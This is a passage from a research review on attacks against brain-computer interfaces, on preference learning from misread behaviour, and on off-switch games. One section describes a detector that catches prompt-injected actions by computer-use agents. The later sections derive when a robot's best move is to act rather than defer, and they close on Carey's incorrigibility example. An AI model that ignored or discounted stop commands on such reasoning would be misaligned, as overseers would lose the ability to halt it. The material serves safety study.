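where X is the EEG recording, Y_f is a set of reference waves for flicker rate f, and ρ measures how closely the two match. In this study it needed only 1.25 seconds of signal.

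### Typing the attacker's letter

Zhang and colleagues took existing recordings of people using spellers, added a perturbation prepared in advance, and ran the recognition software on the result. The table shows how often the software chose the user's intended character and how often it chose the attacker's. Each range runs from the lowest individual result to the highest. For the flicker speller, the researchers used the eight of 35 people for whom it worked best.

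| | People | User's character, no attack | User's character, under attack | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 speller, 15 repeats | 2 | 91–93% | 4–5% | 91–95% |
| P300 speller, people with ALS, 10 repeats | 8 | 79–100% | 3–98% | 3–100% |
| Flicker speller | 8 | 80–90% | 3–78% | 17–100% |

Random noise with about the same energy as the perturbations never lowered anyone's accuracy in these tests by more than seven percentage points. In the flicker speller, the perturbation had about a three-hundredth of the brain signal's power, and the researchers could barely see a difference between the altered and original recordings.

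Repeating the flashes normally makes a P300 speller more reliable. For one participant, going from five repeats to 15 raised accuracy without an attack from 64% to 91%. But it also raised the attacker's success rate from 82.5% to 95%, because each repeat gave the attacker another chance to add the perturbation.

The attack did not work on everyone. One person with ALS still got 98% of their characters right, and the attacker succeeded only 3% of the time, no better than chance. In the flicker speller, the attacker succeeded only 17% of the time against the most resistant person. But that resistance seems to have depended on the software. When the researchers applied the same perturbations to a more advanced recognition program, they succeeded at least 90% of the time for all eight people, including this one.

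The attacker needed EEG recordings from the user, or at least from someone similar, to prepare the perturbation. A perturbation made from one person's recordings usually worked on other people with the flicker speller, but almost never with the P300 speller. The attacker also had to add the perturbation before the software read the signal. With the P300 speller, the attacker had to know exactly when each row and column flashed, and success dropped quickly if the timing was off, while the flicker attack tolerated delays fairly well.

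The attacker did not need to know which character the user wanted or to see the signal beforehand. Earlier attacks needed a complete recording to calculate how to alter the signal, and by then a real device would already have acted. Zhang and colleagues' method could in principle work live, but they tested it only on stored recordings. Nobody was typing during the tests, so the study could not show how a person would react to seeing the wrong letter.

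### When the user cannot object

Someone who tries to type Y and gets N will probably notice. But if they have to use the speller to delete the N, or to type "this is wrong", the attacker can change the correction too.

Zhang and colleagues expect that a person with other ways to communicate would stop using the speller. Someone with severe ALS may not have another way. The attacker could change the meaning of that person's sentences while they watched, or the person might give up and stop responding, and doctors could then conclude that the patient was unable to communicate. A program that learned the person's preferences from such text would instead learn whatever the attacker had typed.

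After a completely successful attack, the signal carries no more information about the user's wishes than the stuck eye tracker's readings did. The attack may be harder to notice, though, because an attacker can spell a plausible sentence, while the tracker's readings were identical and eventually exposed the fault.

The best protection is a second channel that the attacker doesn't control. For example, a carer could read each message aloud and ask the person to look up if it is correct. Asking for confirmation through the speller would not help. A person who has lost all voluntary movement may have no second channel.

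A second channel also has to be fast enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that if brain signals control a wheelchair or an exoskeleton, the user may see the mistake too late, and a single wrong movement could be fatal.

### Attacks that need less access

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes four practical obstacles to attacking brain signals. The attacker may need a new perturbation for every recording, a different one for each electrode, the complete signal in advance, or exact timing. The review considers a "poisoning" attack by Meng and colleagues the most practical at the time, because it avoids all four. The attacker tampers with the examples the software learns from, so that a particular pulse later triggers an answer the attacker has chosen. This requires access to the training data.

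More recent attacks don't need access to the victim's software. Developers now release large EEG models, trained on recordings from many people, for others to adapt to their own devices. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) attacked adapted versions of these models using only the public original and 20 labelled examples of each possible answer. They tested recognition of imagined movements, emotions and seizures. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points across 36 combinations of task, model and training method. It fell by 31.8 points when developers had only lightly adapted the public model, and by 14.0 when they had fully retrained it.

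In one test, the attack cut the accuracy of software that distinguishes four imagined movements from 54% to 2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the attack was steering the software away from the right answer, not just hiding it. But Cong and colleagues calculated each perturbation from the recording and its correct label. A live attacker would seldom have either in time, and Zhang and colleagues' attack needed neither. Cong and colleagues' method also aims only for a wrong answer, not a particular one, so it could disrupt a speller but not make it type a chosen sentence.

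### Radio interference with a muscle armband

All these perturbations altered digital data. An attacker can also interfere with the signal before it is digitized, by using radio waves to create false voltages in a device's wiring. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose et al., 2026) reports that researchers have done this to EEG equipment from about three metres away, and through walls, affecting a speller, a drone control and a meditation device. The attack worked by overpowering the brain's very weak signals. Muscle signals are much harder to overpower because they are hundreds of times stronger.

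Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks*, tried to solve this problem by designing the interference to exploit weaknesses in the recognition software. The target was the Myo armband, a consumer device whose eight electrodes measure muscle activity in the forearm. Software used these signals to distinguish seven gestures, such as a fist and an open palm.

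With the transmitter one metre away, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3%. The software returned the wrong gesture the attacker wanted 25.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% under random radio noise. But random noise also reduced accuracy, to 75.2%, so more than half the loss could have come from untargeted interference. In the spellers, by contrast, random noise had almost no effect.

The effect weakened with distance. Accuracy recovered to 86.4% at three metres and 93.8% at five. At ten times the power, accuracy at one metre fell to 38.2%.

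It is unclear how much of Xie's testing used an armband on a living arm. The paper describes a person wearing the device and making gestures while the transmitter runs, but it also says the gestures came from an existing dataset, and it never states how many people took part. Some of its numbers also conflict. For example, the abstract says the extra power reduced accuracy by another 15%, while the results show a loss of about 20 points. The study is reasonable evidence that radio interference can disturb this kind of device at close range, but the exact success rates need independent confirmation.

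### How realistic is the threat?

None of these studies describes an attack on a user outside an experiment. The most precise results come from stored recordings, and the radio attacks on real equipment are cruder or less well documented. Xie assumed the attacker knew everything about the recognition software, and acknowledged that this overstates the danger in realistic conditions.

*Adversarial Stimuli* (2022) points out that many studies assume an attacker who has already broken into the connection between the headset and the computer. Someone with that much access might find it easier to change the typed text directly. But changing the brain signal lets the rest of the system work normally, so an investigator would find an ordinary-looking EEG recording, and running it through the software again would produce the attacker's letter.

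A radio attacker doesn't have to break into anything but does have to get within a few metres. That rules out attacks on thousands of people at once, but not an attack on one person in a hospital or a shared home. For most people who use an armband to play games, the risk is probably small and the harm minor. The risk deserves more attention when a device is someone's only way to communicate or when it moves their body. Bagley and colleagues warn that security research is falling well behind the development of these devices.

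### Training on the hardest cases

Some defences would keep the attacker away from the signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the timing of the flashes in a P300 speller, and Xie proposes shielding the armband and monitoring for suspicious radio signals. Neither study tested these ideas. Shielding also has to let the armband's own Bluetooth signal through.

Researchers have put more work into making the recognition software itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the software practises on the most damaging small changes that its designers can find:

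minimise over θ: the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with every change in δ no larger than ε

Here x is a recording, y is its correct label, f_θ is the recognition software with settings θ, and L measures how wrong the software's answer is. The inner step searches for the change δ, within the size limit ε, that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error.

According to *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), adversarial training tends to make software worse at reading normal brain signals, so users would put up with more everyday errors to guard against a rare attack. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) reports that making recordings from different sources more alike before adversarial training improves both accuracy and resistance to attack.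 In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) found that a small network resisted attacks better than three established EEG models. But Zhang and colleagues caution that a defence that stops today's attacks may fail against stronger ones.

A related method has helped a robot recognise what a person is doing in a joint assembly task. In *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people inserted 12 blocks into the four sides of a container held by a robot arm. The software tracked the person reaching for a block, and the arm turned the matching side of the container towards them.

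Adversarial training normally assumes that a small change leaves the correct answer the same, as a slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. This is often false for human movement. If the path of someone's wrist shifts a little, they may be reaching for the next block, and software that learned to ignore the shift would misread them. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to a training example that alters the software's answer. The example keeps its old label if the change is tiny, and a human expert decides the label if it is larger. The software then trains on the new examples, and the search starts again.

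*Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (Liu and Liu, 2021) reports the benefit on two earlier tasks. In one, software used about a third of a second of wrist movement to tell whether a person building with Lego was reaching, retrieving a piece, assembling or doing something else. It was right 92.0% of the time with the new method and 81.6% with ordinary training. Ordinary training had reached 85.9% before further training made it worse, so 85.9% is the fairer comparison. In the other task, recognising from camera images whether a person wanted a tool, the new method scored 90.9% and ordinary training 86.5%. These improvements took much more computing time and human effort.

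The scores show that hard examples help when training data is scarce, but they come from ordinary test data, so they don't show how well the method would resist a deliberate attack. The 2023 study didn't test an attack either, or report how often the robot recognised intentions correctly. Its five participants, two of whom had supplied the training data, finished in an average of 66.3 seconds when the robot predicted their intentions and 77.8 seconds when they commanded it by hand. Because the comparison is with manual control, it doesn't show how much the special training contributed.

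The assembly robot also had a safety controller that moved the arm away if it came too close to the person's head or body, regardless of what the software inferred about their intention. When one person reached in before the arm had finished turning the container, the arm stopped and moved aside. A controller like this limits the harm from a wrong inference, including one caused by an attacker. A speller can't have a direct equivalent, because no letter is dangerous in itself.

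### Catching off-task actions by computer-use agents

Text-based agents can also act on the wrong person's wishes, because language models can mistake who is speaking, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The risk is greater for computer-use agents, which click and type on someone's behalf. An agent that visits a web page may follow an instruction that an attacker has placed there.

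*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It quickly approves actions that clearly serve the user's request. For any other action, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, predicts what the action would do and compares this with the request. If the action doesn't fit, the detector explains why, and the agent can try something else.

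The researchers tested the detector on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, 1,000 of them off-task. The most accurate version caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were off-task. The detector was best at catching actions caused by planted instructions and had more trouble when the agent went wrong by itself, for example through faulty reasoning.

They also ran the detector alongside three working agents. Attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time without the detector and 6% with it. The rate fell from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent and from 32% to 2% for OpenCUA-72B, an open model. On ordinary tasks with no attack, the Claude agent's success rate fell by about two percentage points, OpenAI's rose by almost five, and OpenCUA-72B's barely changed. The checks took about seven seconds per step, a quarter of the total time.

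False alarms could be more common in daily use than in the test, where almost half the labelled actions were off-task. Ning and colleagues' figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless actions. If only one action in 100 were off-task and the detector's rates stayed the same, then in every 1,000 actions it would catch about eight of the ten off-task ones and also flag nearly 70 harmless ones. Many of these false alarms would only cause a delay, since the agent gets another chance.

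The detector checks every action against the user's request, so it depends on receiving that request unaltered. If someone used a brain-computer speller to instruct an agent and an attacker changed the sentence before it reached the agent, the agent's actions would match the altered request and the detector would have no basis for flagging them.

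## Preferences learned from misread behaviour

An attacker who changes one sentence misdirects an agent for one task. But some assistants record a person's choices to work out what that person likes. If the record is wrong, the assistant forms a lasting false belief about the person's preferences and keeps acting on it even when its sensors work perfectly.

Researchers call this kind of learning reward inference. It uses a person's choices to estimate how much they value different outcomes. The "reward" is a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes more. When the choices form a sequence, such as the steps of a route, researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning.

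### Tea, coffee and a faulty camera

Here is an example invented for this report. A person reaches for tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the other 30%. A kitchen assistant watches through a camera and assumes noisy rationality, so it can calculate the preference for tea from how often the person takes each drink:

r = ln(P(tea) / P(coffee))

A positive r means the person values tea more, and a negative r means they value coffee more. The table shows the results for three cameras.

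| Camera | Mornings recorded as tea | Estimated preference for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 70% | 0.85 |
| Swaps the drinks in 20% of cases | 62% | 0.49 |
| Mistakes tea for coffee on 40% of tea mornings, with no other errors | 42% | −0.32 |

Errors that are equally likely in both directions make the preference look weaker, but they can't reverse it as long as the camera is right more than half the time. One-sided errors can reverse it, and in this example they make a tea drinker appear to prefer coffee.

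More data makes this worse. After 100 mornings with the one-sided camera, the usual 95% range for the estimate runs from about −0.72 to 0.07, so the person might still prefer tea. After 1,000 mornings, it runs from −0.45 to −0.20, which excludes the true value.

Designers who know how the camera errs can undo the damage. If it catches only 60% of tea mornings, they divide 42% by 60% and get back to 70%. But they need to know which way the errors go, as well as how many there are. The one-sided camera is wrong on 28% of all mornings. Suppose the designers know that figure and assume the errors affect both drinks equally. Their correction is then

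(0.42 − 0.28) / (1 − 2 × 0.28) = 0.32

which puts tea at 32% of mornings and the preference at −0.76. They would have done better to leave the data alone.

Software that trains language models often relies on the same assumption. It learns a reward from people's verdicts on pairs of answers, and some of those verdicts are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that several methods for coping with wrong verdicts assume that errors are equally likely in both directions. In practice, errors can be one-sided, since someone might favour GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. The paper proposes treating one-sided errors as even ones, because the order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary and software can shuffle it. Shuffling would not help the tea drinker, because the camera's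 error depends on the drink, not on its place in a list. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to the camera's problem by letting the chance of an error depend on the content of the answers. Both papers are about written text, so they apply to cameras only by analogy.

### Do small errors stay small?

No assistant will ever have a perfect model of the person it serves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model has to be. They measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

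D = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the model's probability for that action. D is zero when p and q match.

One of their results applies when people choose actions on a continuous scale, like the setting of a dimmer switch. For any recorded set of choices and any assumed model of how people choose, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose reward the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

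The proof constructs this person. In the dimmer example, they like a dim room but are also enormously attracted to a very narrow range of settings at the top. The range is so narrow that it barely affects their behaviour overall, so D stays tiny. If the one recorded choice happens to fall in that range, the assistant concludes that they like bright light.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the quirk would have to occur in exactly the situations the data cover. That is reasonable for ordinary human habits, but less reassuring if an attacker can alter the recordings, because an attacker can tailor the errors to the software.

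The other result gives a limit:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average D

The average on the right covers the situations the person actually encounters. The bound is linear in D but applies to the *squared* error, so designers have to cut D to a quarter to halve the error it allows.

The bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the fit gets steadily worse as the assumed reward moves away from the best one, and c measures how sharply it worsens. If behaviour hardly changes with the reward, c is small and the bound allows large errors.

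Under the second assumption, to use Hong and colleagues' example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. They found that this assumption can fail even in a simple case. On a grid of nine squares, moving up was the best choice when a certain reward was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it was between 4 and 6.

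The theorem is about how people act, not how cameras record them, but an assistant that treats each record as the act can't distinguish the two, so the tea example can still show how the bound behaves. D is 0.015 for the camera with even errors and 0.168 for the one-sided camera, an increase by a factor of 11.5. The squared error rises from 0.13 to 1.37, a factor of 10.7. Limiting the size of the error doesn't ensure that the assistant infers the right direction of preference. After an error of that size, it would still have concluded that someone who loved tea preferred it, but this person's preference was weak enough for the error to reverse it.

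### Simulated people and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on small grids, where simulated people could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer, less valuable stop. Lava lay on the way, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The assistant assumed they made neither mistake when it tried to work out how much they valued the goal.

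They also used Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues studied players' mistaken ideas about physics. The assistant had to infer where the landing pad was by watching simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In both settings, when the model of the person was slightly wrong, the inferred reward was also only slightly wrong.

For the human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained software to imitate them as a group. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed expert piloting would infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers then changed the assistant's model of the player in steps, from expert piloting to the imitation of real players. The assistant's estimate of the pad's location improved as its model became more like the real players.

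This is encouraging, but the test was easy. It involved inferring only one number, and the "real" behaviour was an average of ten people rather than that of any one person. Each intermediate model was also a mixture that already contained the right answer, which designers don't have when they improve a model of a real user.

### When a tiny error reverses the order

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured reward error. In the drinks example, a small change in the preference for tea, from 0.01 to −0.01, changes which drink comes first, but a much larger change, from 1 to 100, does not. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

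By that measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the standard noisy-rationality model, can guarantee a small error after even the slightest change in the observed behaviour. This result is more directly relevant to perception than the earlier bound, because a camera that misreads people changes the behaviour the assistant observes.

A reversed preference order is not always a serious harm. Suppose someone takes tea on 50.5% of mornings and coffee on the rest. If the camera misses one tea in 50, it records tea on 49.5% of mornings, and coffee wrongly ranks first. This person has almost no preference, so they would hardly mind getting coffee.

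Skalse and Abate also show that even the smallest mistake about how much someone discounts the future, or about how actions change the world, can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The assistant may infer large bonuses and penalties that cancel out only if its assumptions are exactly right. A wrong β causes no error by their measure, because it scales all the rewards by the same factor.

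These theorems cover every conceivable reward, including very odd ones. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some out might avoid the problem, provided the true reward is not among them. Their results are compatible with the linear bound, because errors can stay small under favourable conditions but are not guaranteed to do so otherwise. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

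*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is again more hopeful, for the case where a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. The loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter. The proof assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. With the one-sided camera, the reward that best explains the record favours the other drink, so it isn't close to the true one.

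### Options the person never had

An assistant can also record every choice correctly and be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

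The assistant could misjudge the tea drinker's preference in the same way even with a perfect camera. Suppose the tea tin is empty on 40% of mornings and the assistant doesn't know. The person takes tea on 70% of the other mornings, which is 42% of all mornings, so the assistant again estimates the preference as −0.32. The record looks the same as the one from the faulty camera, but replacing the camera wouldn't correct the estimate.

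Under noisy rationality, the probability of a choice depends on all the options the person had, known as the choice set. If the robot gets the choice set wrong, it compares the person's choice with options they never considered, or leaves out options they rejected.

Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid with lava. They compared a robot that knew which routes the person could have shown with one that was wrong about them. The table gives the average loss caused by the mistake, over 24 cases of each kind. A negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

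| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes caused no loss. The last average is high because a few cases had very large losses, up to 24.7.

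The first two averages mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when both versions are equally likely.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of possible routes left out the other bad one, and every other route on the list was shorter and crossed less lava than the one the person took. The person seemed to have picked the worst route available, so the robot inferred that they preferred long routes and lava.

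In another test, the simulated person had a believable human habit of considering only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests this. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and it took the person's silence about that route as a rejection, which led to a loss of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This is sensible when the extra options include some that are worse than the person's choice. It would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong by including among the options a better packet that the shopper hadn't seen. If the person chooses something the robot thought impossible, the robot can at least detect the mistake easily and fall back on cautious behaviour.

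Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) traces it back to a 1977 paper by Charles Manski, which allowed for choice sets the researcher can't see. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) explains why choices alone don't reveal preferences. Someone who noticed only tea on 42% of mornings and only coffee on the rest would produce the assistant's record whichever drink they preferred. Researchers therefore have to assume limits on how attention affects choice before they can infer preferences, while a kitchen assistant has the easier option of checking the tin.

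### Biased people can be easier to read

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that perfectly rational people are often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and had an assistant that knew the bias infer what they wanted. In small random decision problems, all but one of the kinds of bias they tried could make the inference better than it was with a fully rational person.

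In a driving simulation, an assistant had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed only 0.3% of the information the assistant needed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 50%, because those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

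This works only if the assistant knows about the bias. When it treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. A rough idea of the bias was often enough, though. For example, an assistant that knew the driver was short-sighted but misjudged how much could still do better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up their true preferences. Their results concern decisions and apply only partly to perception. Designers can correct for a systematic camera error once they know its form, as they can for a bias. But a camera that misreads behaviour can only lose information, while a bias can make someone's behaviour reveal more about their preferences.

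An observer's assumptions also strongly affect what it can infer about the preferences of people who are still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes fade over time, it can identify the learner's favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others. With stronger assumptions, such as noisy rationality, it can estimate the rewards themselves, and does so more accurately in situations the learner has visited often.

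### Learning a job through a poor camera

Shahryari and Doshi (2017) studied misperception itself in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*. Their learner inferred a patrolling robot's behaviour partly from the sound of its movements. It treated the robot's true position and actions as hidden and estimated them from the sound.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person. The person picked up each onion, inspected it and put blemished ones in a bin. Changing light made the software confuse good onions with bad ones, and the software sometimes misjudged what the person was doing. They estimated the error rate at about 30%. People walking in front of the camera also blocked its view.

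Their method estimates a lasting preference by combining an observation model with a behaviour model, as an assistant can do to infer a single goal. Where someone blocked the camera's view, the method also accounts for everything the camera might have seen.

After learning from 12 recordings, the arm sorted 50 artificial onions. It put 25 in the bin, 23 of them correctly, and missed seven blemished ones. With an older learning method, it put 26 in the bin, only 16 of them correctly, and missed nine. Both methods had the same observation model, so the experiment shows that the new method used it better, but not how much worse the arm would have done without one. The researchers also had to supply the error rates themselves, and a household robot's designers might not know those rates for every kitchen.

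A record of what people did can also be accurate but omit what they saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, software may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

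Their method assumes the doctors were competent and calculates the smallest amount of missing information that would make their decisions look sensible. They tried it on real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When the software was given only the time elapsed, the adjustment required was 13.7 on the researchers' scale. With all the recorded measurements, it was 5.6. That remaining 5.6 may reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside.

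With these adjustments, the software matched about 90% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 55% to 63% for ordinary reward inference. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the method adjusts the reward separately for each patient's stay until the decisions fit. It also can't distinguish missing information from bad medicine, so if the doctors were making mistakes, it would adjust the reward to fit those too.

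Sometimes the person giving feedback, rather than the assistant, misses something. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of someone who judges computer code without noticing a security flaw. The assistant can sometimes still work out what the person values, but only if it correctly models what they believed about the code.

All these corrections depend on knowing how the record goes wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward, rather than assuming it, from cases where the reward is already known. The kitchen assistant could do something similar by asking the person what they drank on 100 mornings and comparing the answers with its camera's record. It would find about 28 teas recorded as coffee and no coffees recorded as tea.

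## Stop commands that are misread or discounted

Asking people what they drank helps only if the assistant gives their answers more weight than its own record. The same goes for the more urgent command to stop. An assistant that has learned the wrong preference may be almost certain that the person wants it to carry on when the command arrives. Theorists have studied whether it would then stop, mostly in small mathematical games where they can calculate the robot's best move exactly.

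### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

In an assistance game, only the person knows the shared goal, and the robot has to learn it by watching and interacting with them. Researchers first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) but later renamed it because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory, as Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) explains.

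*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to examine the common worry that almost any task gives a capable robot a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't finish the task if it is turned off.

In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either presses the off switch or lets it go ahead. The action is worth U to the person, and the robot being off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

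| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In an example invented for this report, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, a rational person allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

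In general, the gain over the robot's next best move is the smaller of two amounts:

gain = min( P(U > 0) × average U when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0 )

The robot's incentive to let a rational person switch it off is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. A rational person presses the switch only when the action is bad, so the press gives the robot useful information. The robot has good reason to protect itself from lightning, though, because lightning strikes whether or not the action is good.

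*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, and gives the robot the further options of blocking or causing its own shutdown.

The argument weakens when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should be in little doubt about what to do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

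gain = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as the action gets better, and C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot does better by waiting when it is unsure how good the action is and the person tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones. If the robot is certain (σ = 0), any chance that the person will overrule it makes waiting worse than following its best guess.

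In this game the person operates the switch. Once the robot has decided to wait, pressing the switch turns the robot off, and there is no signal for it to misread. Many of the assistants in this report instead receive their stop command as a raised palm, a sip on a straw or a glance, which they have to interpret.

### When the robot has to read the command

Now change one thing in the invented example. The person still knows whether the action is worth +10 or −10, but signals "go" or "stop" instead of operating a switch. The robot misreads a fraction e of the signals, in either direction. If it follows the signal it perceives, the result is worth

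0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting at once is still worth 2, so deferring is better only while e is below 0.4. That limit depends on how sure the robot was beforehand. If the action is good with probability p and the stakes are equal, deferring is better only while e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good does better to ignore the signal if it misreads more than one signal in a hundred.

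This calculation is a special case of a formula that Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derive in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, where the person can make the wrong choice with any probability. The arithmetic is the same whether the error is the person's, as in their game, or the robot's, as here. A robot with a poor camera therefore has the same reason to overrule a sensible adult as a robot with a perfect camera has to overrule a toddler.

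The robot's choice depends on its *estimate* of e. Suppose it actually misreads 5% of signals, but its designers have told it that it misreads 45%. Following the signal would be worth 5.5, but the robot calculates 1.5. Acting at once is worth 2, so it does that instead. The person wants it to stop in 40% of cases, and the robot acts in all of them, although it would have read 95% of those stop commands correctly. Even if the person could repeat the signal before the robot acted, it would need to see "stop" three times in a row before it thought the action more likely bad than good.

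Underestimating the error rate does less harm here than overestimating it. A robot that misreads 45% of signals but assumes it misreads 5% will follow them and get 1.5 instead of 2, a loss of 0.5 compared with 3.5 for overestimating. This doesn't hold in general. If the action were good 99% of the time, following a noisy signal would be the worse mistake.

It also matters which way the errors go. If the robot sometimes misses a stop but never sees one that isn't there, every stop it sees is genuine, and it has no reason to ignore any of them. Only false stops justify doubt. Designers who give the robot a single overall error rate may therefore teach it to distrust stop commands because of errors that affect only "go". (Missed stops are still dangerous, as the Waymo recall over hand signals showed.)

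Researchers often recommend making a robot uncertain about what people want so that it won't resist correction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who communicates their preferences to a robot. The robot estimates those preferences by machine learning, then acts, defers or does nothing. If the person can make mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

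Uncertainty gives a robot more reason to wait for a person's decision only if the robot is uncertain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who makes the robot distrust an earlier, noisy reading of a customer's preferences. This makes the robot less sure of its goal, so it has more to gain by waiting, but it is also less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. If the robot instead distrusts the stop signal, it has less to gain by waiting.

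All these calculations assume that asking loses no value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results of the off-switch game depend on this assumption. In the invented example, if each wait reduces the value of the outcome by 1, the highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile falls from 40% to 30%.

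### A robot with the wrong idea of value

So far the robot has always been right about what its evidence could mean. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops that assumption. ("Corrigible" is the field's word for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The person tells the robot which action to take. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

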